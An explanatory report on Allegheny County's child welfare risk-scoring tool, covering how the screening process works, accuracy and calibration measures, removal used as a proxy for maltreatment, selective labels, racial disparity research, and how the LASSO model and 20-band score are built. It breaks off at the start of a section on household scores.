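# Child welfare risk scoring: how harm can arise when every model works as specified

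## How a report of neglect becomes an investigation, and where the score enters

Child welfare risk scoring uses a statistical model and government records to estimate how likely a reported child is to have a particular outcome recorded later, most often placement in foster care. Child protection agencies use the estimate to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The best-documented example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (the Allegheny tool), which the Department of Human Services (DHS) of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, began using in August 2016. The county has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh. Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the tool as the first of its kind in child welfare and still lists it as part of the county's intake work. Allegheny County DHS (2024) lists similar systems in Los Angeles County and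 in three Colorado counties.

A family can come to harm even when the model predicts what its builders designed it to predict and the staff follow their rules. To judge whether and how that happens, we need to know who does what in the county's offices and at what point they use the score.

*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the process. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan built the tool under contract to the county, still work with the county on other projects, and disclose an interest in a data analytics company. These ties matter more for the paper's conclusions about the tool's effects than for its description of procedure, which largely matches the county's own.

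### From the phone call to the court

Suppose a school nurse calls the child protection hotline about a seven-year-old who keeps arriving hungry and unwashed, and adds that the mother may be using drugs again. Such a call is ordinary. Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 neglect reports made between January 2010 and September 2019. The most common allegation was inadequate physical care, in 29 percent of reports, followed by substance abuse by a caregiver, in 22 percent. Schools made 13 percent of the reports.

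State staff classify each call before the county acts on it. If the caller alleges abuse as Pennsylvania's statute defines it, such as physical or sexual abuse, the call is an abuse report. It goes into the Child Protective Services category, and the county must investigate it. The nurse's call is a neglect report. It goes into the General Protective Services category, which covers neglect, truancy, drug use by parents and other concerns, and the county may investigate or dismiss it. Neglect reports made up about 82 percent of referrals after the county began using the tool, according to Allegheny County DHS's *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool [Phase 2]* (2024). About 9 percent of the neglect reports in the Rittenhouse sample also include an allegation of physical maltreatment. The software calculates a score for both kinds of report, but the score is used in the decision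 only for neglect reports.

The nurse's report goes to a call screener in a central county office. The screener checks the account with the nurse and against official records, adds anyone else who lives in the household, and looks up each name in the Data Warehouse, which links county records from child welfare, jail, the courts and other services. After reviewing the allegation and the family's history, the screener runs the tool. The tool usually shows a risk score from 1 (lowest) to 20 (highest) on a bar that shades from green to red.

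For some households, the screen shows a notice instead of the score. A "high-risk protocol" notice means that the software has set the decision to "investigate" by default, and the report will be sent for investigation ("screened in") unless a supervisor overrides it. A "low-risk protocol" notice means that the default is to close the report without an investigation ("screen it out"). If neither protocol applies, there is no default, and the screener weighs the score together with everything else on file. In every case, the screener makes a recommendation and a supervisor reviews it.

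If the county screens the nurse's report in, an investigator from a regional field office takes over. The investigator visits the home, talks to people such as teachers and relatives, and may collect medical information. State law requires the investigation to end within 60 days of the report. During or after the investigation, the investigator and a supervisor decide whether to open a case, which generally means they think the family needs continuing services or oversight. An open case can lead to monitoring by a social worker, voluntary or mandatory services, or removal, in which a court orders the child out of the home and into foster care. A court can also order removal at any time during the investigation, even if no case has been opened.

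Out of every 100 neglect reports in the sample, the county investigated about 44 and closed the rest without investigating. A child was removed from home within three months in about four of the 44 investigated cases and roughly one of the 56 closed cases. The figure for closed cases is calculated from the study's published totals.

Only the screening staff and their supervisors see the model's score. Investigators do not, nor do the caseworkers who take on a family once a case opens. County officials said in 2017 that they withheld the score to avoid biasing the people who visit the home, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Allegheny County DHS using algorithm to assist in child welfare screening*. Screeners and investigators also work in different buildings and have little chance to talk. Allegheny County DHS concludes that the score "does not affect" the later assessment of maltreatment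 or the decision to remove a child. This is true only in the narrow sense that the people making those decisions do not see the score. The score helps determine which families investigators visit, and a family that no investigator visits is much less likely to face a removal hearing.

### What the county wanted, and what it built

Before August 2016 the county used no assessment tool at this point. Screeners relied on professional judgment. They could open the Data Warehouse, and the county expected them to, but it gave them little guidance on how to weigh what they found there and had no way of checking whether they had looked. They almost never learned what became of the families they had screened in or out, so they had little chance to improve. By Allegheny County DHS's reckoning, they were sending investigators to almost half of the lowest-risk cases and screening out one in four of the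 highest-risk ones. (The county does not say how it measured risk for this comparison. If it used the model's own scores, the figures show disagreement with the model and not error as such.)

The county says the tool should help screeners miss fewer children whose conditions may lead to maltreatment, spare families an intrusive investigation where maltreatment is unlikely, and use data more consistently. Intake staff make more than 80 decisions a day, and a model can process a long file faster than a person can.

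For each child in the household, the model estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will order that child's removal within two years. The screener sees only the highest score among the children. The model uses removal as a proxy for maltreatment, which the county cannot observe directly. Erin Dalton, then a deputy director of DHS, acknowledged this in the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, saying that the concern was serious abuse and neglect, that no perfect predictor of these existed, and that the researchers had built the best model they could from the recorded outcomes. The county's current web page describes the score less precisely, as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years".

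The inputs are administrative records about everyone on the report: the children, the parents, other members of the household and the alleged perpetrator. They cover earlier reports and contacts with child protection, jail and court involvement, other county systems, and the child's birth record. Race is not a predictor, but screeners can often tell a child's race because the caller describes the child or the linked records show it.

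The tool has gone through three main versions, and a figure for one of them does not automatically hold for another.

Version 1 (V1) ran from August 2016 to November 2018. One of its two models predicted removal, the other predicted whether a screened-out child would be reported again, and the screener saw the higher of the two scores. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes Version 2 (V2), which kept only the removal model. V2 also added birth records and the allegations in the current report, left out public benefit records because their format had changed, and came with revised high-risk and low-risk protocols. Rittenhouse and colleagues date V2 to November 2018, while Allegheny County DHS puts the rollout in December. The county adjusted the model again in January 2019, when the available data changed. Version 3 (V3) followed in July 2019.

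V3 appears to be the version in force in 2026. Rittenhouse and colleagues call it the most recent version in their paper, last revised in May 2026. Allegheny County DHS published the latest full statement of the rules in April 2024. Under those rules, the high-risk protocol covers scores of 18 to 20 in households with a child under 16, and the low-risk protocol covers scores of 1 to 12 in households where every child is at least seven. Rittenhouse and colleagues use the same score bands, which they say match the most recent protocols.

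The evaluation that Allegheny County DHS summarizes counts "full implementation" only from 27 October 2019. That is more than three years after screeners first saw a score, and the same month the county widened the low-risk rule. "After the tool" can therefore mean quite different periods in different studies.

### Accuracy and error

Six made-up families are enough to explain the few statistical terms people use when they argue about the tool. In this example, the model predicts each family's chance of removal and flags any family at 50 percent or above. The county investigates all six, so every outcome is known.

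| Invented family | Predicted chance of removal | Flagged? | Child removed within two years? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | Yes | Yes | Correct flag |
| B | 65% | Yes | No | False positive |
| C | 55% | Yes | Yes | Correct flag |
| D | 45% | No | No | Correct non-flag |
| E | 35% | No | Yes | False negative |
| F | 20% | No | No | Correct non-flag |

A false positive is a flagged case without the outcome, like family B. A false negative is an unflagged case with the outcome, like family E. Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. If the model flagged families at 30 percent and above, it would catch E but also flag D.

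The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random case that had the outcome above a random case that did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In the table, three families had a removal and three did not, which makes nine pairs. A outranks B, D and F. C outranks D and F but not B. E outranks only F. The model ranks six of the nine pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.67.

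Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if its predicted chances match how often the outcome occurs, so that about 30 percent of cases given a 30 percent chance have the outcome. The three flagged families have an average predicted chance of 67 percent, and two of them had a removal. The other three average 33 percent, and one of them had a removal. As far as six cases can show, the model is calibrated, even though it gets B and E wrong. Calibrated models still make such errors, since a calibrated forecast of 67 percent implies that about a third of such cases will not end in removal.

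The real figures are fairly close to the toy ones. On cases held back from training, V2 reached an AUC of 0.76, meaning it ranked a pair correctly about three times in four. The AUC was slightly lower for Black children (0.74) than for other children (0.77). The developers first reported 0.77 to 0.78 for V1, but later said this was too high because they had split some sibling groups between the training and test data.

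A score of 20 in V2 marks the top 5 percent of past cases by predicted chance of removal. About 55 percent of those cases ended in a placement within two years. Vaithianathan and colleagues put the rate for all reports that the high-risk protocol would have flagged at 47.6 percent in a table and "around 43 percent" in their text. On either figure, more than half of the flagged reports did not lead to a removal in that time. The model's builders judged it good enough to deploy. Vaithianathan and colleagues also noticed a small calibration flaw, in that the scores of non-Black children ran slightly high compared with those of Black children.

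The county's decisions can be wrong whether or not a screener agrees with the model. Rittenhouse and colleagues define errors in these decisions separately from errors in the model's predictions. They count a decision as a false negative when the county screens out a report and a child enters foster care within six months. They use two definitions of a false positive because neither is quite satisfactory. One counts every investigation that isn't followed by a foster care placement within six months, and the other counts every investigation that substantiates no allegation.

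Before the tool, when people screened alone, false positives far outnumbered false negatives under the foster care definition. False positives made up 37 percent of neglect reports involving White children and 43 percent of those involving Black children, while false negatives made up 1.5 percent and 3 percent, respectively. These are shares of all neglect reports in each group. They differ from the standard error rates, which divide false positives by the number of cases without the outcome and false negatives by the number with it.

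### Harm in two directions

"False positive" and "false negative" are statistical labels for errors, and either kind of error can harm a child or a family.

The county can do too much by investigating a family for no good reason, and a court can do too much by removing a child who would have been safe at home. Needless investigations are far more common, and they still matter to the family because an investigator's visit carries an implied threat that the child may be taken. *Pete Buttigieg's Darkest Hours Reveal a Hidden Reality of Child Welfare Investigations*, from the advocacy group Children's Rights, argues that most states define neglect so broadly that poor housing, a lack of child care or missed school can set off an investigation even when parents are doing their best. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but the county's own category of neglect reports includes truancy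 and inadequate housing.

The county can also do too little, by closing a report and leaving a child in a home where someone goes on to hurt or neglect them. Researchers can look for such cases by counting children who enter foster care within six months of a closed report. Maltreatment that nobody reports again does not appear in child protection records.

An investigation that ends without a removal isn't necessarily needless, since it may have brought the family help. Rittenhouse, Simon and Lacey (2025), in *Child Maltreatment Investigations and Family Well-being*, compared children whose scores fell just above the cut-off for a default investigation with children just below it. Those above it had fewer injuries and more preventive health care over the next two months. The study also found that investigations made it more likely that a parent went to jail. The same investigation can therefore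 help a child and seriously harm the family, and calling it a "false positive" leaves out both effects.

The child protection system investigates about a third of all children in the United States before they turn 18, and Black children are 88 percent more likely than White children to be investigated. In Allegheny County, about half of all referrals involve a Black child, while 13.5 percent of residents are Black. The second figure covers residents of all ages, so it is only a rough guide to the share of children who are Black. This gap in who gets reported exists before any screener or model handles a report. It may reflect differences in poverty and in the risk of maltreatment, bias among the people who call, or some of each, and researchers disagree about the proportions.

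### The question

Can the screening system harm children even when each component works as specified? Its components include the model, the high-risk protocol, databases, screeners and offices. A component works as specified when it follows its written design or job description, whatever the result for families.

This report is about harm that arises when every model works as specified, so some failures fall outside it. During the tool's first year, a technical fault caused screeners to see some incorrect scores. Any harm that followed would be serious, but it would result from the fault, and the remedy would be to fix it. Harm caused by a screener who ignores the rules also falls outside this report.

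Any way of screening reports will send investigators to some homes that did not need them and miss some children who did. The county's screeners were making both mistakes before 2016, so errors alone do not settle the question of harm. The harm has to be measured against either the judgment-only screening that came before or another arrangement of the same parts that the county could have chosen. It also has to come from how the parts fit together, not just from people's inability to foresee the future.

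Whether serious harm can occur when every model works as specified matters beyond child welfare. Much work on AI safety aims at model-level alignment, which means making an individual model behave as its developers or users intend. How much protection this offers depends partly on whether serious harm requires a misbehaving model. A specification can itself be wrong, and people who agree on every fact about the Allegheny tool may still disagree about whether a model that follows a wrong specification is faulty.

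## What the model predicts: removal from home, not maltreatment

The Allegheny tool can predict removals as designed and still give screeners a poor idea of which children are in danger. How well removal indicates danger depends on what a recorded removal represents.

### Why the developers chose removal

A predictive model needs thousands of past cases with known outcomes, and no county has that for maltreatment. Most abuse and neglect happens at home. Many incidents go unreported, and children often remember them poorly or selectively. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) dates the project to 2014, when the county asked for proposals and picked a team of outside researchers. The team had to choose an outcome to predict from events that officials had already recorded.

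Each candidate outcome had a defect. A new hotline report depends on who is watching the family and how willing they are to call. Substantiation, an investigator's formal finding that the evidence supports the allegation, depends on what the investigator can establish in a few weeks. Hospital diagnoses of maltreatment have the advantage of coming from outside the agency, but doctors rarely record them and miss most cases.

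Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, explain why a related tool in Colorado, also built by Vaithianathan and her colleagues, predicts removal. They write that officials have some discretion over foster care, but that a placement is still one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own records. More people have to agree to a removal than to a phone call, including an investigator, a supervisor and a judge. The extra people may add little scrutiny, though, since supervisors and judges in Michigan rarely disagree with the investigator's recommendation, according to Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2023) in *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*.

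Removal is also fairly easy to predict. *Medicaid claims alone have high sensitivity but low specificity* describes a model that predicts abuse and neglect among children aged ten and under from their public health insurance claims. The model reached an AUC of 0.62, which the paper contrasts with 0.78 for the Allegheny tool, which predicts removal. The two models differ in their inputs as well as their outcomes, so the contrast does not show that removal is the better target. Some of the Allegheny tool's advantage may come from using a family's child protection history to predict a child protection decision. If a long history makes investigators more willing to seek removal, it will predict removal whether or not it indicates danger.

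The developers know that the proxy is imperfect. In an endnote, Rittenhouse and colleagues concede that removal decisions "may be subject to error and biases". They argue that the tool probably did not change the rate of such errors, so researchers can still learn from comparing the years before and after it arrived. That is a reasonable defence of the comparison, but the model would still reproduce a constant bias in removals, as it would any other pattern in the data.

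### Danger and official behaviour in one number

Two things have to be known to say how often a group of investigated children will enter foster care: how many of them are being maltreated, and how often officials remove children who are and children who are not. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given":

P(removal) = P(removal | maltreatment) × P(maltreatment) + P(removal | no maltreatment) × P(no maltreatment)

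P(maltreatment) is the danger that screeners care about, and the two conditional rates describe what investigators and courts do. The records contain only removals, the left-hand side of the equation, so the model cannot separate the danger from the official behaviour.

In an invented example, two groups each contain 1,000 investigated children. In each group, 100 children suffer serious maltreatment, and courts remove 60 of them. The groups differ only in how often courts remove children who are not being maltreated.

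| Invented example | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Children seriously maltreated | 100 | 100 |
| Removals among them (60% in both groups) | 60 | 60 |
| Children not maltreated | 900 | 900 |
| Removals among them (2% in Group 1, 6% in Group 2) | 18 | 54 |
| All removals | 78 (7.8%) | 114 (11.4%) |

A perfectly calibrated model correctly gives children in Group 1 a 7.8 percent chance of removal and children in Group 2 an 11.4 percent chance. If the agency flags everyone above 10 percent, it flags every child in Group 2 and none in Group 1, even though both groups face the same danger. More data would not help, because it would only make the 11.4 percent estimate more precise. The error comes from reading the number as a measure of danger, which the wording on the county's web page encourages.

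The model can score the groups differently only if its inputs contain some information about group membership. They may do so even when race is left out, because jail records or earlier reports may be more common in one group. If the inputs contained no such information, the model would predict 9.6 percent for everyone (assuming groups of equal size), which is too high as a forecast of removal for Group 1 and too low for Group 2. An auditor checking calibration would report that as a flaw.

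V2 was slightly miscalibrated, because Black children were removed somewhat more often than other children with the same score. The developers could have fixed this by raising Black children's predictions. That would have improved the tool if the extra removals reflected extra danger, but if they reflected a greater readiness to remove Black children, it would have made the tool a worse guide to danger even as its calibration improved. Nobody can determine from the calibration figures which explanation is correct.

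Caseworkers' opinions can enter the records well before a case reaches court. In *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, Saxena, Repaci and colleagues (2022) examined 2,000 child protection cases in Washington State in which caseworkers had filled in a standard risk form and written notes. The parent's "cooperation with agency" was the strongest predictor of the overall risk rating. Cooperation describes how a parent responds to a caseworker, which may or may not resemble how the parent treats a child. In nearly a third of the cases where the notes described an unsafe home, the form recorded no risk. Allegheny's model draws on different records, so these figures don't measure how much opinion its data contain.

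### The outcomes nobody sees

The model predicts whether a child will be removed from home if the county investigates. The county closes more than half of neglect reports without a visit, and for those nobody knows what an investigation would have led to. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because an earlier decision (here, whether to investigate) determines which cases have a usable outcome.

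To see the effect on training, suppose there are 100 reports about families whose records are identical in the model's data (the figures are again invented). The screeners, who have also spoken to the callers, send investigators to the 40 families that worry them most, and 12 of those cases end in removal. If investigators had also visited the other 60 families, six more removals would have followed, so the right prediction for a family with this record is 18 percent.

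A developer who trains only on the investigated reports gets a removal rate of 12 out of 40, or 30 percent. This is too high because it reflects something the screeners heard on the phone, which the training treats as an effect of what is in the file. A developer who trains on all 100 reports, and counts each closed report by whatever happened next, gets a rate that is too low because families that nobody visited are counted as families where nothing was wrong. Without a visit, perhaps one of those 60 children enters foster care after a later call, which makes the rate 13 percent.

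An ordinary accuracy test exposes neither mistake, because the developer draws the test cases from the same records. Among investigated reports held back from training, 30 percent do end in removal, so the first model looks perfectly calibrated. An AUC computed on investigated reports likewise measures how well the model ranks families that screeners had already thought worth a visit, but screeners use the score on all reported families. A proper test would require the county to investigate a random sample of the reports it meant to close, or researchers to find a setting where families were selected for visits by chance.

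Removal leaves a different blank. Once a child is in foster care, no one can observe whether the parents would have gone on to hurt that child at home. In a test of the model, a flagged child whom a court removes counts as a correct flag, and nothing that comes to light afterwards can turn it into an error. A needless removal therefore makes the model look better. (It also stays in the records for any later retraining.)

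Selective labels can shift scores in the opposite direction from bias in removals. Suppose screeners refer less worrying reports for investigation when the child is Black. The investigated Black children will then be in less danger, on average, than the investigated White children. A model trained on investigated reports will therefore tend to score Black children too low, even if a greater readiness to remove them pushes their scores up. Which effect is larger is hard to determine without outside evidence.

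### Equal danger, unequal placement

Some outside evidence comes from Michigan, where the hotline passes each call to the available screener who has been waiting longest, and local offices mostly assign investigations by rotation. Which official a family gets is therefore close to random. Baron and colleagues used this to estimate "unwarranted disparity", the difference in treatment between Black and White children who have the same potential for future maltreatment at home. They count a child as having that potential if the child, left at home, would come under a new investigation within six months.

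Researchers can't observe that potential for children in foster care. If a screener's calls never led to a placement, all the children on those calls would stay at home, and researchers could see what happened to every one of them. Because chance assigned the calls, these children would represent all reported children. No such screener exists, but many Michigan screeners come close, so Baron and colleagues extended the trend among them to a placement rate of zero. They estimated an average potential of 12.9 percent for Black children and 14.1 percent for White children. From those averages they could calculate how often officials investigated or placed children with and without the potential.

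The screening estimates use 206,570 calls from January 2017 to June 2019, and the estimates for investigators use 244,576 investigations going back to 2008. At equal potential, screeners referred calls about Black children for investigation 5 percentage points more often than calls about White children. Investigators then placed Black children in foster care 1.7 points more often. Over the whole process, a call about a Black child was 1.1 points more likely to end in foster care. Since 2 percent of all calls end in foster care, the gap is 55 percent of the average rate.

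Screeners account for 13 to 19 percent of the placement gap, depending on the order of the calculation, and investigators account for the rest. The screeners' share is small because only about 3.4 percent of investigated children enter foster care. At that rate, 5 extra investigations per 100 calls produce about 0.17 extra placements, or roughly 15 percent of the 1.1-point gap. The estimates also do not depend heavily on the hypothetical screener. When Baron and colleagues tested the extreme assumptions that none, or all, of the placed children would have come under a new investigation, the gap among investigators stayed between about 1.2 and 2.1 points.

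Baron and colleagues' figures fit into the formula above, with a new investigation standing in for maltreatment. Among children who would have been investigated again within six months if left at home, courts placed 8.5 percent of Black children and 4.5 percent of White children. Multiplying these rates by the share of such children in each group gives 1.1 of the 2.6 placements per 100 calls about Black children, and 0.6 of the 1.7 per 100 calls about White children. More than half the placements in each group therefore involved children who would not have been investigated again. Either courts removed many children who would have been safe, or a new investigation within six months is a poor measure of danger. Baron and colleagues accept that it captures only what reaches the agency.

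White children in Michigan also had slightly more potential for a new investigation than Black children, but lower placement rates. The choice between these two reasonable proxies can therefore reverse the order of the groups. A perfect model would rank Black children higher on average if it predicted placement, and White children higher if it predicted new investigations.

The Michigan gap also differs from the one in the invented example, which came entirely from removing children who were not being maltreated. In Michigan, the gap among children without the potential for maltreatment was about half a point, and most of the disparity was among children with it. Baron and colleagues interpret this as a sign that officials may leave too many White children in dangerous homes. Their interpretation relies on earlier Michigan research in which foster care improved the schooling of children in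 borderline cases and reduced their later contact with the criminal justice system. Foster care may not have the same effects elsewhere. But if Baron and colleagues are right, a model trained on such placements would score some endangered White children too low, and the harm would come from leaving them in those homes.

The same study has direct evidence that a removal depends on the official as well as the family. Among children with the potential for further maltreatment, White investigators placed Black children in foster care 8.4 points more often than White children, while Black investigators placed them 5.7 points less often. Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024), in *Unwarranted Racial Disparity in U.S. Foster Care Placement*, extended the analysis nationwide and again found most of the disparity in this group. The disparity shrank between 2008 and 2020, mainly because officials placed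 fewer Black children from this group. A removal recorded in 2008 may therefore have a slightly different meaning from one recorded in 2020.

Other researchers attribute most of the racial gap to differences in exposure to risk. In presenting this case, Rittenhouse and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison by Drake and colleagues, which found that national racial gaps in substantiated abuse largely matched those in infant mortality, low birth weight and premature birth. Child protection workers do not influence which babies are born early, so the similar gaps suggest that the same hardships contribute to both. Poverty is associated with higher rates of maltreatment, and recent studies suggest that it is a cause. Several studies find that the racial gaps in reports and foster care shrink, and sometimes reverse, once researchers account for income.

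Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies cover different groups. The research on exposure compares all Black and White children, while the Michigan study covers only those already reported to the hotline. Hardship could explain most of the difference in reporting rates between Black and White families, and officials could still treat the reported families unequally.

A similar explanation partly accounts for the findings of Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023) in *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*. They found that Black children are over-represented in most foster care systems mainly because agencies investigate them more often, and that investigators then remove Black and White children at similar rates. Similar removal rates do not guarantee equal treatment. Among Michigan children under investigation, the potential for a new investigation was 17.5 percent for White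 children and 15.5 percent for Black children, so removing equal shares of both groups would still mean treating children with the same potential differently.

The studies that account for income leave a harder disagreement about the role of poverty. Poverty may put children in danger, or it may lead officials to see danger where a family lacks money. Adjusting for income removes both effects from the racial gap. Baron and colleagues deliberately leave the second in, so their measure counts unequal treatment that works through poverty as unwarranted. For the Allegheny tool, the two effects fall in different terms of the formula. A score ought to reflect a real difference in P(maltreatment), but a difference in the conditional rates means that children with the same maltreatment status are removed at different rates. Removal records show only the total, so they can't separate the two.

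Rittenhouse and colleagues adapted the Michigan method to Allegheny, but only for screening. They found that before the county adopted the tool, screeners sent reports about Black children for investigation roughly 9 to 10 percentage points more often than reports about White children at the same risk. They measured risk by whether children left at home were placed in foster care within six months. If officials were more likely to place Black children than White children in the same danger, this measure would overstate the danger to Black children, and the true gap in screening would be wider than the estimate.

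### Hospital records as a check on the proxy

The developers reply that if the scores predicted only what the agency will do, they should not predict events outside its control, such as injuries that bring a child to hospital. If children with high scores are injured more often, they argue, the scores must contain information about danger.

Grimon and Mills tested the idea with the Colorado tool. That model works much like Allegheny's, and its predicted chance of removal rises from below 0.5 percent at a score of 1 to 14 percent at 15 and 48 percent at 20. They linked the children to statewide hospital records that the developers had never had. Few doctors enter a diagnosis of maltreatment, so they built an index of harm from six kinds of hospital visit, including injuries, urgent admissions, emergencies that ordinary care might have prevented, and drug-related visits. They looked at children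 whose scores the workers could not see, so the scores could not have changed what the workers did.

Harm rose steadily with the score across racial, ethnic, income and gender groups. Children who entered foster care during the study also averaged 0.46 standard deviations more harm on the index than those who did not. Grimon and Mills worked with the developers' support and within their wider research programme, but the hospital records were independent of the model. These results are good evidence that a high score carries some information about danger, and they count against the view that the model predicts only how officials tend to act.

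The Colorado result does not show whether equal scores mean equal danger. If danger varied from child to child within each group in the invented example, injuries would rise with the score in both groups, as they did in Colorado, but children in Group 2 would still receive higher scores than equally endangered children in Group 1. Only 3.6 percent of the 4,681 Colorado children, or about 170, were recorded as Black, which is too few to compare their injury rates with those of other children at the same score with any confidence.

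Hospital records also capture some kinds of maltreatment better than others. They show broken bones and overdoses, but a child who goes to school hungry and unwashed, like the one in the nurse's call, may never see a doctor about it. This matters because Allegheny screeners use the score only for neglect reports. Colorado's model also does not use the allegation in the current call, which Allegheny's has used since V2. The Colorado result makes it likely that Allegheny's scores track injury too, but it does not show how closely.

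The missing comparison is between children from different groups who have the same score. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for health care in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019). They examined a program that health systems used to choose patients for extra help. It predicted the cost of a patient's care rather than the patient's need for it. At the same score, Black patients were sicker than White patients, because the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs. The program predicted costs well, so testing its accuracy against cost would not have revealed the failure, whether one calls it misalignment or a badly chosen target.

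Removal, like health care cost, measures what an institution did about a problem. In child welfare, the likely direction of the error is less clear, because the institution may do too much for one group as well as too little for another. The error is also harder to find, because researchers have no record of neglect comparable to the patient illness records that Obermeyer and colleagues could check scores against.

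### Risk and the benefit of a visit

To decide where to send an investigator, a screener needs to know how much a visit would reduce the chance of serious harm, which even a perfect measure of danger does not show. Suppose one family has a 40 percent chance of serious harm, which a visit would lower to 38 percent, perhaps because the agency has already tried everything it can offer. Another has a 15 percent chance, which a visit would lower to 5 percent. Visiting 100 families of the first kind prevents harm in two of them, while visiting 100 of the second kind prevents it in ten. A model that ranks families by risk always puts the first kind above the second.

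Predicting removal makes this worse in one respect, because a visit may help a family while the child stays at home, for example by leading to a doctor's appointment or a place in a drug programme. Rittenhouse and colleagues (2025) found fewer injuries among children just above the cut-off for a default investigation, and they attribute the improvement to the investigation itself rather than to removal or the jailing of a parent. Some of the families who would gain most from a visit may therefore be unlikely to have a child removed, so the model would give them low scores.

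Workers may see the difference. Grimon and Mills suggest that they did in the Colorado trial, where children did better when workers had the score, although the workers did not send more investigators to the families who scored highest. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis of Casenotes* (Saxena, Moon and colleagues, 2023) summarizes interview research reporting that screeners in Allegheny were trying to decide something other than what the model predicts, and relied more on their understanding of the family's circumstances.

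The high-risk protocol is based on the assumption that the families most likely to face a removal are also the ones most worth investigating. The 2025 study supports that assumption for children close to the cut-off, at least for their health over the next two months. It cannot show whether a family scoring 20 gains more from a visit than one scoring 18, or how much benefit is lost when the county closes a report on a family scoring 8.

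## How county records become one score and one recommendation for a household

The high-risk protocol uses one score for a whole household. To produce it, the county's software collects records on everyone named in a report, estimates each child's chance of removal, converts each estimate to a score from 1 to 20, and keeps the highest. People chose the rule for each step, and some of those choices change which families get a visit but barely change the model's measured accuracy.

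The V2 report by Vaithianathan and colleagues and *The Devil is in the Details* give the fullest account of the steps. The second is an audit that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published in June 2023 with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), whose statistical work has been used by truth commissions and international tribunals.

### Linked records

The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported that the Data Warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people, from 29 human service programmes. The tool uses only some of these records. V2 used records from child welfare, the county jail, juvenile probation (court supervision of young offenders) and behavioural health (publicly funded mental health and addiction care), along with birth records.

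Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) explains how the software gathers county records. The screener enters the details of the call, and one click produces the score. The software must work out which records belong to the same person, because one person can have several identity numbers. A matching program looks for duplicates, but if it misses one, the score leaves out whatever the county filed under the second number. If the county holds only basic details such as age and address for everyone on the report, the software gives no score. About one report in ten received no score in April 2017.

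### From records to a probability

To build V2, the developers started with 82,211 entries, each for one child named in one report between April 2010 and July 2014. They kept the 45,801 entries that had led to an investigation, fitted the model to about 70 percent of them and held back the rest for testing. They kept all the children on a report in the same portion, which avoided the mistake that had inflated V1's accuracy. A ratio in their appendix implies that about 18 percent of the investigated children entered foster care within two years.

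Each entry had 451 variables. Some were counts, such as the number of reports about the child in the past 90 days or the number of months a parent spent in the county jail in the past year. Others were yes-or-no facts, such as whether the mother was married, whether the current report alleged truancy, or whether Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) paid for the birth. The Medicaid variable still carried some information about poverty, even though V2 left out public benefit records. When a record was missing, the variable was set to zero, although in many cases a second variable showed that the record was missing.

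The model multiplies each variable by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Statisticians call this logistic regression:

z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₄₅₁x₄₅₁

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here the x's are the child's variables, the b's are the weights, and p is the predicted chance of removal. In a hypothetical case, a child with a total of −2 has a 12 percent chance. If a parent's old jail booking adds 0.5 to the total, the chance rises to 18 percent.

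Ordinary logistic regression gives nearly every variable some weight, including variables that matched the outcome only by chance. The developers therefore used a variant called LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which adds a penalty for every weight. In its standard form, it chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

−(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + λ Σⱼ |bⱼ|

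The first part measures how badly the predictions fit the n training entries, where yᵢ is 1 if child i was removed and 0 if not. It is small when the removed children have high probabilities and the others have low ones. The second part is a penalty. It adds up the sizes of all the weights except b₀ and multiplies the sum by λ, which sets how heavy the penalty is. A variable keeps a weight only if moving that weight slightly away from zero improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. Every other variable gets a weight of exactly zero and drops out. V2 kept 126 of the 451 variables.

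To choose λ, the developers divided the training entries into ten parts, fitted the model on nine, computed the AUC on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had been used for testing. According to the ACLU, they then took the largest λ with an AUC within one standard error of the best. (A standard error measures how far an estimate tends to stray by chance.) Choosing λ this way makes the model simpler but slightly less accurate.

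LASSO reached an AUC of 0.760 on the entries held back for testing, compared with 0.640 for ordinary logistic regression. Two methods that combine hundreds of decision trees did about as well, at 0.763 and 0.758. No single model was clearly best by AUC, and the developers preferred LASSO partly for the sensible engineering reason that a list of weights is easier to install and debug.

LASSO also makes it hard to draw conclusions from any single weight. If two variables carry nearly the same information, such as a parent's time in jail over one year and over three, LASSO may keep either one, and which one it keeps can depend on small chance variations in the training data. A weight on a jail record therefore does not show that jail itself makes removal more likely.

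### From a probability to a score

The developers ranked the predicted probabilities in their test data and divided the list into 20 bands, each holding 5 percent of the entries. A child in the top band scores 20. The cut-offs come from reports made between 2010 and 2014, so a child the county scored in 2021 got a 20 if their predicted chance of removal would have been in the top 5 percent of those older reports. The share of children who score 20 today may not be 5 percent.

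Equal bands also mean that the difference in probability between one score and the next varies along the scale. In the Colorado tool, the chance of removal rises more than twice as much between scores of 15 and 20 as between 1 and 15. Low on the scale, a small difference in probability can move a child several places. A screener can't see this from the coloured bar. The ACLU notes that Chouldechova and colleagues, who examined V1 in 2018, called the choice of 20 bands "not a principled decision".

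### From several children to one household

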